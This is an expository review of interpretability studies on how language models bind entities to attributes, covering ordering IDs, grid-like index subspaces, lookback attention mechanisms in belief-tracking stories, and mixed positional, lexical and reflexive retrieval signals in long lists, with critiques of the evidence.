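A shared ordering ID doesn't prove that the text links two things. Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that nothing was in any box. One version mentions an apple, puts Box E "somewhere else" and describes the bell and Box F as "scattered around". The ordering ID values of the objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than with the original passages. The model apparently numbers the things it reads about whether or not the text relates them.

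This also suggests a way to bind that takes very little computation. A model could number the objects and the boxes separately, then pair those with equal numbers, without passing any information between them. That would work for all the passages about Alice and Bob, but it fails when one entity has several attributes.

### A grid for entities with several attributes

In their next paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied such passages. In one example, a table is manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico. A brush is then designed in France and crafted in China. The mark "second entity" would fit both France and China, so the model also needs to record how each country relates to the brush.

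They propose that the state at an attribute token carries two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, both numbered by first appearance. Together the indices pick out a cell in a grid:

| | First relation (manufactured in) | Second relation (designed in) |
|---|---|---|
| First entity (table) | Australia | Italy |
| Second entity (brush) | China | France |

France is the fifth country in the text, but its cell is "second entity, second relation". If this is right, the model must give each attribute the number of the entity it describes, rather than rely only on separate counts of entities and attributes.

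Dai and colleagues tested the proposal on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 passages in each of five domains, such as countries, cities and jobs. Each passage described three entities through four relations, giving twelve attributes in total. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the passages as short stories to make the wording more natural.

They recorded the state at each attribute token in layer 15 and labelled it with its two indices. Then they fitted a partial least squares regression, which, unlike PCA, uses the labels. It finds a few directions along which the states and labels vary together, and predicts the labels from those directions alone.

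With just two to five directions in the 4,096-dimensional state, the regression predicted nearly all of the variation in the indices ($R^2$ close to 1). The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20. When the states were plotted along the top two directions, the points formed a rough grid, with the entity index increasing one way and the relation index another.

The regression worked almost as well when they replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 3, 9, 27 or with irregular increasing numbers. They conclude that the states preserve the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. This is weaker evidence for order than it seems, because a regression with several directions can fit many labellings of four well-separated groups. A labelling that broke the order, such as 1, 4, 2, 3, would have been a useful comparison.

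### Moving attributes around the grid

They then edited the states. The question gave one example of a pattern for the model to continue: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. The question doesn't repeat the wording of the passage, so the model can't answer by finding the matching phrase and copying the next word.

In one test, the researchers moved the state of an attribute such as "Berlin" towards 10,000 points spread across the grid and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" each time. The score was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly towards the edges. Some cells didn't appear in some domains, which they attribute partly to reducing the subspace to two dimensions.

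Another test used an analogy as the question. After the passage about the table and the brush, "given like table to Australia, brush to" should produce China. The researchers shifted the relation index at "Australia" from first to second, which should make the model answer France, the country where the brush was designed. The score for China fell and the score for France rose. Shifting the entity index at "brush", or either index at the last token, had the corresponding effect. They report these results as changes in score, so it is unclear how often the model's final answer changed.

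These edits suggest that the model takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the entity in question, then combines them at the last token to find the right cell. A fairly small set of attention heads in the middle layers seems to carry out much of this computation, since accuracy dropped sharply when Dai and colleagues disabled them.

### Shuffled passages and the relation index

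In the ordinary passages, the twelve attributes always come in the same order. A regression could therefore fit the grid using each attribute's position in the passage, without any entity or relation index.

To check this, they shuffled the order of the second and third entities' attributes, or removed some of them, and left the first entity's unchanged. A regression fitted to the original passages still predicted the indices in the altered ones with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and a regression fitted to the altered passages also predicted the indices in the originals. The result also held when the passage alternated between entities, giving one fact about each before returning to the first. They also fitted new regressions to 13 other arrangements of entities and relations, with an $R^2$ of around 0.95.

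So the indices aren't just a count of attributes, although the drop from a nearly perfect fit to 0.8 suggests that position in the text influences them somewhat.

The relation index is harder to interpret because, in the sample passages for each domain, the first entity always introduces the relations in the same order: manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in. "Second relation" and "designed in" are therefore the same label, and shuffling the later entities doesn't separate them. The regression may be recovering the type of relation from the state, rather than its order of mention.

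Dai and colleagues found some evidence that the subspace also encodes meaning. When they described an entity as having two jobs and hating two others, the two current jobs were close together in the subspace, and so were the two hated ones. Meaning doesn't affect the entity index in this way, because they sampled the entities at random.

If the relation index partly encodes meaning, a regression fitted in one domain should carry over only partly to another, since "designed in" has no counterpart among family relations. The conference version of the paper reports such partial transfer, with an $R^2$ across domains typically between 0.45 and 0.8.

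They raised these scores by first adding a translation vector to each state, and infer that the domains share a consistent structure. I would not put much weight on this result because their formula defines a separate vector for each cell, so choosing the vector already requires knowing the indices. Adding it replaces the cell's average state in one domain with its average state in the other, which would help even if the two domains had nothing in common.

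### Reading the pairing when the answer follows a stereotype

The entity index can reveal the correct pairing even when the model's answer is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this in Tulu-2-13B with passages that give people's genders only indirectly. In one, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the Singapore resident is male, and the Canada resident is female. The CEO is therefore female, but a model asked directly may follow the stereotype and answer that the CEO is male.

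They fitted the regression on passages with other entities and used it to predict the entity index from the state at "female". Here the correct index is "second", for the CEO. They compared it with asking the model and with propositional probes, an earlier method for reading pairings from hidden states. The figures for those two are estimates from bar charts in the earlier work:

| Method | Passage fits the stereotype | Passage contradicts the stereotype |
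|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Propositional probes | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Entity index | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The hidden state at "female" thus seems to hold the right entity even in many cases where the model's answer is wrong. But in the example, the genders come in the same order as the occupations, so a regression that only detected "second gender mentioned" would also give the right index. Testing passages that give the genders in the opposite order would distinguish the two explanations.

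It is also unclear how well the method works on ordinary text. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, the regression recovered the indices better for passages that resembled its training data.

### From a fitted subspace to what the model uses

A regression can find a direction that predicts the labels even if the model doesn't use that direction. The edits are fairly convincing evidence that the model's answers depend on the subspace, because the answers changed in the specific way that the indices predict.

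The comparison with random directions is weaker evidence. Pushing the states along the fitted directions greatly reduced accuracy, while pushing them along random ones had little or no effect. But a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses. The control shows that not every push of this kind reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that the fitted directions contain only indices. Pushing the states along directions for other content, such as the country itself, would be a harder test.

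Whether an edit works can also depend on how the direction was found. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how models choose between two values for the same thing, such as its colour in a picture and its colour elsewhere. In Qwen2.5-3B, hand-built directions had no more effect than the baseline, which switched about 58% of answers. A subspace trained to switch the answers gave full control with at most four dimensions. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the information is absent or unused. However, training a subspace on the answers may find a way to change them that the model doesn't normally use. The 2024 ordering direction is less open to this objection because PCA used neither the answers nor the order to find it.

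Attention heads offer more direct evidence, since they do the matching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to the right box in lists of nine pairs. The researchers compared keys whose place in the list matched the query with keys whose place didn't, and found that the difference lay in a subspace of two or three dimensions that encodes order. The heads use this order information, since swapping this part of the keys between two boxes moved some of the attention from one to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

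Most of the attention moved only when the researchers also swapped a second subspace, of nine or ten dimensions, which held the item's identity. Even together, the two subspaces did not explain all of the attention score. Order is therefore only one of the signals these heads use.

### What the index leaves out

An ordering ID at "Thailand" indicates "second entity", not "Bob", so a reader still has to find the name that carries the same index.

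In the stereotype test, the researchers could skip the last step because they had written the passages and knew that the second entity was the CEO. In ordinary text, counting names may give the wrong index. If a story mentions Bob's landlord in passing, it isn't obvious whether the landlord gets an index. Dai and colleagues leave open how models select the entities that receive an index, and what happens when an entity changes role, such as when a person first appears as someone's boss and later becomes the subject.

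It is safer to decode the index at the names too, but this probably needs a separate regression. Dai and colleagues fitted a new projection for each kind of token when they edited their questions.

The state at "Thailand" might also contain the name "Bob" itself. The identity signal in the attention heads suggests that attribute tokens carry something like this, but a regression trained to predict the numbers one, two and three can't recover it.

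## Tracing how the answer is fetched: lookbacks

When Dai and colleagues edited the ordering ID at the box's letter in the question, the model answered with a different object from the list. So the ID at the question somehow leads the model to a word in the passage. Prakash and colleagues traced the steps in between and found that one pattern, the lookback, occurs several times.

### One reference, two copies

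A lookback starts from a reference at some token, such as the ordering ID at "Bob". Attention copies this reference to two later tokens. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a still later token where the model needs the payload. Attention from that token then matches the pointer with the address and copies the payload forward.

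In symbols, an attention head gets its query at the later token $t$, and its key and value at the earlier token $s$, by multiplying the hidden states by learned matrices:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_s = W_K h_s, \qquad v_s = W_V h_s$$

Suppose $h_t$ contains a pointer $p$, and $h_s$ contains an address $a$ and a payload $y$. The attention score then includes the term

$$\frac{(W_Q\, p)^\top (W_K\, a)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

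If this term is much larger for $s$ than for any other token, almost all the attention goes to $s$, and the head adds roughly $W_O W_V h_s$ to the state at $t$. The matrix $W_O$ converts the head's output back to the size of a hidden state.

The pointer and the address only need a large dot product after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have transformed them, so they don't have to be identical vectors. The payload isn't used in the match, so it can be any information the model has stored beside the address that $W_V$ preserves.

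Prakash and colleagues distinguish a lookback from an induction head, a well-known circuit that continues a repeated phrase. An induction head relies on a token that stores which token came just before it, so when that earlier token reappears, the model can find what followed it last time. In a lookback, the model places a copy of the same reference at each end of the match.

### Two characters, two containers, two drinks

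The stories follow a few fixed templates. In the simplest, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. If it is about Bob and the cup, the right answer is "unknown". The drink is the attribute, and the character and container together identify it.

The dataset, CausalToM, combines 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. Most experiments were on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

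Take the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers it in five steps:

1. It gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it adds copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup to the drink's own ID.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to those words in the question, and from there to the last token, the colon after "Answer".
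4. At the colon, the two IDs act as a pointer. They match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the payload, which is the ID "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" then becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time attention brings back the word. This is the answer lookback.

The experiments place these steps in the following layers:

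| Contents of the hidden state | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the character and the container | Their names in the story | 20 to 34 |
| Copies of both IDs, and the drink's own ID | The drink in the story | 33 to 38 |
| ID of the drink that answers the question | The last token | 34 to 52 |
| The drink itself | The last token | From 56 |

These are the layers where a swap had the predicted effect, so they needn't mark exactly where the information first appears or disappears.

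On this account, the model attends to "coffee" twice, first to retrieve its position as the second drink and then to retrieve the word itself. It isn't obvious why attending once isn't enough, since the word was already there the first time.

### An answer that fits neither story

The evidence for the answer lookback comes from swapping the hidden state at the last token. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second.

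Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's state from the run on the second story into the run on the original, one layer at a time. If the copied state held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held the names "Carla" and "cup", the model should look them up in the original story and output "coffee". But if it held only the mark "first drink", the model should output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

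In layers 34 to 52, the model said "beer". From layer 56 it said "tea", in all 80 cases.

So for almost 20 layers, the part of the last token's state that determines the answer encodes order. Someone who looked there for Carla or coffee might well find neither, even though the model is about to answer correctly.

Both stories follow the same template, so the first drink also sits at about the same token position in each. This swap alone therefore can't distinguish order of mention from position in the text.

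### Exchanging the references inside the story

To find the address, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. "Coffee" is the second drink in the original and the first in the reversed version. They replaced the state at each drink with the state at the same word in the reversed story, which exchanged the references without changing the words. The model then answered "beer" when asked about Carla and the cup. The swap worked best in layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers it didn't produce this answer, presumably because the drink's state didn't yet contain the references.

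The swap's effect peaks by layer 38, which doesn't quite fit this account. The drink's own ID is also supposed to serve as the address for the answer lookback, which happens after layer 52. The swap exchanges that ID too, so it should keep working until then. The evidence that the drink's token holds references is good, but exactly what each lookback does is less certain.

They also swapped the states at the characters and containers, again using a story with the order reversed. In layers 20 to 34, this changed the answer to the other drink, but only if they froze the states at the drinks. Without freezing, the changed IDs spread to both the drinks and the question, so the pointer still matched the right address. Feng and Steinhardt saw the same thing when they swapped the IDs of both the people and the countries, which restored the correct answers.

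These swaps show what the states contain, but they don't directly show that attention heads match a pointer with an address. Prakash and colleagues support that step with only a correlation. The heads whose query matrices overlap most with the pointer's subspace are in the later layers, where the answer lookback should happen.

### Other models and less uniform stories

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern of results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although in these models they swapped only whole states and did not isolate a subspace. The pattern also held in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

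They then tried some of the experiments on BigToM, a benchmark of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. They took the last token's state from one story and put it into an unrelated one. In one example, the right answer was originally "almond milk", the second of two possibilities. The inserted state came from a story where the first possibility was right. In layers 33 to 51, inserting it made Llama-3-70B-Instruct switch to "oat milk", the first possibility in its own story. The two stories are worded quite differently, so a pointer to a fixed token position would be unlikely to land on the right word.

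But the pointer occupied significantly different subspaces in BigToM and CausalToM, although it had the same meaning in both. A decoder fitted to one kind of story may therefore fail on another, even if the model uses the same procedure for both.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) tested the last-token swap with lists of four facts, such as who eats what. If the inserted state came from a question about the third fact of another list, for example, the model should answer with the third fact of its own list. It did so in 80.9% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 72.0% in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 51.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This test is harder than the one with two drinks because the model has four facts to choose from.

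Zhou also tested what the models count. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. After a question about Carol, the last token's state was closer to the typical state for a second fact than to that for a third name in at least 96% of cases in all three models. Zhou concludes that the state counts facts. It could equally be counting foods, since the pear is the second food, which would match the drink's ID in the answer lookback.

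In Gemma, Zhou also observed the answer replacing the pointer from one layer to the next. The 72.0% comes from swaps at layer 22. At layer 23, swapping in the state made the model produce the first token of the other list's answer in 67.0% of cases. One result was "baked apple crumble", with the first word from the other list and the rest from the model's own list. At that depth the last token apparently holds only the next piece of the answer, and the model fetches the remaining pieces as it writes them.

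### When one character can see the other

Some of the CausalToM stories add two sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he also knows that the cup contains coffee. To answer a question about Bob and the cup, the model has to connect him with a drink he didn't pour.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The sentence about Bob's view of Carla produces its own reference, which they call a visibility ID. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and the other goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer.

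They tested this with pairs of stories in which Bob either could or could not see Carla. Copying the states of the sentence about visibility from the first kind of story into the second should change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee":

| Tokens whose states they replaced | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
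| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked by itself. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the address and the pointer coming from different stories and so no longer matching. This is plausible, but a gap would also appear if the model moved the information from the sentence to the question in stages. Halfway through, part of it would be in each place, and replacing either part alone might not be enough. The result therefore supports a visibility lookback less firmly than the "beer" result supports the answer lookback.

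The payload's contents are also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences. This made the expected answer less frequent, and the loss persisted beyond the early layers, where the model is still working out which character is which. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, "second character", which the model would use to find Carla's drink. But with only two characters, a simple signal to include the other person's action would have the same effect. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* likewise describes the payload's meaning as only partly settled. Stories with three characters could distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about visibility in such stories.

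Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared beliefs stated outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", with beliefs the model had to infer from what Anna saw in a story. Changing what she saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases and left stated beliefs almost unaffected, so only inferred beliefs seem to need the visibility lookback.

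Models seem to represent both kinds of belief in much the same place. In the base models, a subspace trained to control one kind also controlled the other, with 74 to 97% of the strength it had on the kind it was trained for. Steele and colleagues found a separate subspace at the question that selects between the character's belief and reality. It may be related to a lookback's pointer, but they note that showing this would require a test on the queries and keys.

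Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, came closer to such a test in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their stories, a food truck moves to another street, and a character either sees the move or misses it. They computed the average difference between the last token's states in the two cases, then subtracted it from that token's state in stories where the character had missed the move. After this change, the heads that fetch the answer attended more to the truck's new location than to its old one. Transferring only the changed queries to an otherwise unaltered run shifted the answer in the same direction, though by less.

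The signal isn't specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues estimated a similar difference from stories about photographs, which also show how things were before a change. On questions about beliefs, this version moved the gap between the two answers' scores by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the version from belief stories. A version estimated from Python code with copied and shared lists moved it by 15.6. The model probably uses one general mechanism to choose between an old value and a current one.

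Sahin and colleagues also point out that with two candidates, it is hard to tell a pointer from a bias that shifts the queries towards one of them. The same caution applies to the visibility experiments.

### An earlier circuit for boxes and objects

The answer lookback has a forerunner in Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B lists of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. By replacing the signals between pairs of attention heads and watching the probability of the right object, they reduced the mechanism to 72 heads in four groups:

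- At the box's letter in the list, one group collects information about the surrounding clause.
- At the same letter in the question, a second group picks this up and works out the position of the right object.
- At the last token, a third group brings that position over from the question.
- Also at the last token, a fourth group uses the position to attend to the object and fetch the word.

The model still answered 66% of the questions correctly when the output of every head except those 72 was replaced with its average. The full model also scored 66%, and random guessing among the objects would give 14%.

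They used the same kind of swap that later produced "beer" to identify what the middle groups carry. When they swapped in signals from a question about the third box in another list, the model answered with the third object in its own list. At that stage they described what the groups carry as the object's position, and had only early evidence that this position was relative to the list.

The last group matters most for deciding where to read an attribute. It took the object from the object's own token, not from a copy at the box's letter. In the 2025 experiments, information about the drink also moved directly from the drink's own token to the last token in the later layers.

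The same 72 heads also accounted for most of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. They reached 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version trained on conversations, and 88 and 89% in two versions trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic versions answered 82% of the questions correctly. When Prakash and colleagues took the output of the heads that fetch the word in these versions and copied it into the original Llama-7B, the original model did equally well. So fine-tuning had mainly improved a mechanism that the original model already had.

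### How the mechanism develops in training

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch and followed the mechanism as it formed. The model read 17-line programs with assignments such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`, and had to give the value of one variable. To find `w` in this example, it had to follow the chain back through `j` and `k` and ignore other chains.

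Training went through three phases. In the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and about 12% of its answers were right. From step 1,200 to 14,000, it used the shortcut of giving the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This brought accuracy to 56%, because long chains tend to start near the top. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

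The model kept the shortcut for the first line even after it had learned the general method. When the answer was on that line, the number usually went straight to the final colon in an early layer. Otherwise it moved along the chain, from one right-hand side to the next, in layers 6 to 9. These tokens come before the question, so the model had worked out the values of variables before the question specified which one was needed. In the stories about Bob and Carla, by contrast, the model doesn't move the information about the drink until the question appears.

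The address is different too. Wu and colleagues found two subspaces at the value's token, one for the number and one for the name of the variable on the left. Swapping the number subspace had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping the name subspace did in 87%. So in this model the attribute's token holds the entity's name, not just a mark for its order. This shows that a transformer can learn to look things up by name, though findings from a small model trained only on such programs may not apply to large language models.

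Zhou ran the tests for order of mention on ten checkpoints of an ordinary language model, OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens of training, the model's state at the end of a question still depended mainly on which person the question named. By 42 billion tokens, the state depended on the order of the facts, though the model answered only half the questions correctly. So the pointer seems to form well before the model can use it reliably.

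### A pointer that moves from a word to the final colon

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a similar retrieval in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model had to answer questions like "What is the letter inside the star?"

They paired runs with different images and different questions, and chose the letters so that each kind of information they might transfer would lead to a different answer. Copying the state at the final colon from one run to the other changed nothing up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, it made the model give the letter from its own image, but from the panel that was correct in the other run. From layer 30, the model gave the other run's letter. The colon therefore holds a pointer to a panel before it holds the answer,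 as in the stories with drinks.

The pointer first appears, weakly, at the word "star" in layers 16 to 20. Transferring the outputs of 16 attention heads at that word redirected the answer in 85.9% of cases. Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the pointer from there to the colon, and 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 use it to read the letter from the image.

This study also provides direct evidence about queries and keys, which the CausalToM experiments lack. Replacing only the queries of eight heads at the word "star" made the model look up the other run's shape in its own image in 81.0% of cases. Replacing only the image keys that eight heads read made it look up its own shape in the other run's layout in 83.1% of cases. Replacing both moved the pointer itself in 95.0% of cases. So the query and the key carry separate halves of the match, as the lookback equations require.

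The model has a second route to the letter, however. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the 32 heads at the colon from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because it had also copied the letter from the image into tokens between "star" and the colon. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they blocked both routes. A token can therefore contain the answer and supply it when needed, even if the model can answer without that token.

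If several panels contain a star, the model has to list all their letters and keep track of its place. After each letter, the state at the comma records the position in the image of the last panel the model has dealt with, rather than the number of letters written so far. Gandikota and colleagues copied the state from a comma where the model had dealt with the panels up to the fourth into a run that hadn't listed anything yet. The model then started with the first matching panel after the fourth in 98.4% of cases at layer 20.

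### Short stories that the models already get right

The CausalToM experiments use only stories that are a few sentences long and built from a handful of templates, in which every character handles exactly one container. Ordinary text often mentions the same person several times or describes someone without naming them, and it isn't clear which ordering IDs a model would assign in those cases.

Prakash and colleagues also chose models that do well on the task and stories that those models answer correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95% of the time without the sentences on visibility and 92% with them. Many other models did much worse, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (72% and 31%) and Gemma-3-27b-it (53% and 39%). The layer ranges therefore describe how retrieval works when it succeeds. A wrong answer could come from a missing address, a pointer to the wrong drink or a failure to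 fetch the word, and these experiments don't show which is common.

The small number of candidates is another limitation, because *Mixing Mechanisms* found that retrieval by order alone doesn't explain how models handle longer lists.

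## Longer lists: three signals that pick out the answer

The stories in the lookback experiments have two or three characters, so a mark like "second character" is easy to store and to match. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger gave models lists of up to 20 statements like "Ann loves pie" and then asked about one of them. Order of mention reliably identified the answer only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, the models also used the identity of the items.

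The two or three items in one statement form an entity group. The ten tasks cover subjects such as objects in boxes, musicians at a festival and chemistry experiments. The nine models come from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only two of them did all ten tasks, and the other seven did the tasks about boxes and music.

Many older models can't handle lists this long. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists that assign a task to each entity, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity. They looked for the list length at which recall drops more than halfway from the model's score with a single pair to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for later ones. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs all the way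 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24. (A finer measurement of models up to 3 billion parameters found no clear effect of the recipe beyond that of size, but it included only three modern models.)

The models in *Mixing Mechanisms* stayed above 98% accuracy as the lists grew, even though they relied less and less on position, according to *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's 2026 conference talk. So the results below mostly concern different ways of reaching a correct answer, and only occasionally errors.

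### One swap, three possible answers

Take the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The last token could find the answer with any of three signals:

- The **positional signal** is the place of the group in the list, here "fourth". It plays the role of the ordering ID in earlier work.
- The **lexical signal** is the identity of the item in the question, "Tim". The model looks for whatever goes with Tim.
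- The **reflexive signal** is a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which the model has to obtain in an earlier step. The model then finds "tea" in the passage and outputs it.

In an ordinary run all three lead to "tea", so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second passage that pairs the same words differently: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea". This time the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's hidden state from this run into the run on the original passage. The copied state should contain "second", "Ann" and a pointer to "pie", and in the original passage these belong to three different groups:

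| What the model uses from the copied state | Matching group in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second group" (positional) | Joe, jam | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann, ale | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete, pie | pie |
| Nothing | Tim, tea | tea |

As in the lookback experiments, the last token holds this information only in some of the layers before it holds the answer. In gemma-2-2b-it, the smallest of the nine models, these were layers 16 to 18. For each model, the researchers used the last layer before the model retrieved the answer.

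### Why a model would need a pointer to the answer

One-way attention is the reason for the reflexive signal, which seems roundabout because a model that can point to the answer has apparently already found it.

A lexical lookup can't answer the question "Who loves tea?" The token "Tim" would have to hold a copy of "tea" for the word in the question to match, but "Tim" comes before "tea" in the passage, so its hidden state can't contain anything about tea. The token "tea" can hold a reference to "Tim", though. When the question mentions tea, the model can fetch that reference from the passage as the payload of one lookback, then use it as the pointer for a second lookback that finds "Tim".

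If the question asks what Tim loves, the model doesn't need the extra step. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so the state at "tea" can include Tim's identity, which "Tim" in the question can match directly.

The swap alone can't show whether the copied state holds a pointer or the finished answer, because the model would output "pie" in either case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second passage so that its answer, for example "cod", appears nowhere in the original. If the copied state held the finished answer, the model would output "cod". It didn't at the layer used for the main experiments, so the state apparently held a pointer to something the original passage didn't contain.

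One layer later, the same swap did produce "cod", so the model isn't merely avoiding words that are missing from the passage. A further test stopped the last token from attending to the item that the pointer picks out. The model could then no longer produce that item at the earlier layer, but it still could at the later one.

### Position becomes blurred in the middle

With 20 groups, the positional signal alone determined the answer when the copied state came from a question about the first or last group. For groups in the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the answers.

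That figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three signals but clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated, becoming rarer with distance. The model therefore still has approximate order information in the middle of the list. If the positional signal indicates the tenth group, for instance, the model might answer with the item from the ninth or eleventh.

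In groups of three, the models relied on different signals depending on which item the question asked for. They used mostly the reflexive signal to retrieve the first item, mostly the lexical signal to retrieve the last, and both to retrieve the middle one. This is expected with one-way attention, because the last item can store the identities of the other two but the first can't.

The signals also affect each other. When the lexical signal pointed to a group near the positional signal's group, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When it pointed to a group near the reflexive signal's group, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other signals, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared. If the item that the lexical or reflexive signal referred to was missing from the original passage, the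 model used position instead, with its usual imprecision.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score $Y_i$ that the model gives to the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

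Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of exactly one group, by a weight that depends on where that group is in the list. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The width of the curve varies with its place in a list of $n$ groups:

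$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

They fitted the weights to gemma-2-2b-it on the music task with 20 groups. For each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, they ran 150 swaps and averaged the probability the model gave each of the 20 candidates. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

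To compare the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities, they used one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. The columns show which item of the group the question asked for:

| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
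|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Exact position does worse than the uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, which scores poorly whenever the model spreads its answers out.

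The 0.44 understates the importance of position. Once the formula allows for the blur, position alone averages about 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from describing the positional signal better rather than from adding the other two signals. The same is true of qwen2.5-7b-it on the music task, where exact position scored 0.53 to 0.56, blurred position 0.78 to 0.86, and the full formula 0.92 to 0.94.

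The 0.95 measures how closely the formula matches average probabilities after swaps in which the signals usually conflict, not the share of answers the formula gets right. In an ordinary run the signals agree, so even a crude model of retrieval would usually predict the correct answer.

### More pairs and more text

A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of three, so the extra length, rather than the number of groups, might weaken the positional signal. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. In both gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, the positional signal for the middle groups weakened as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20.

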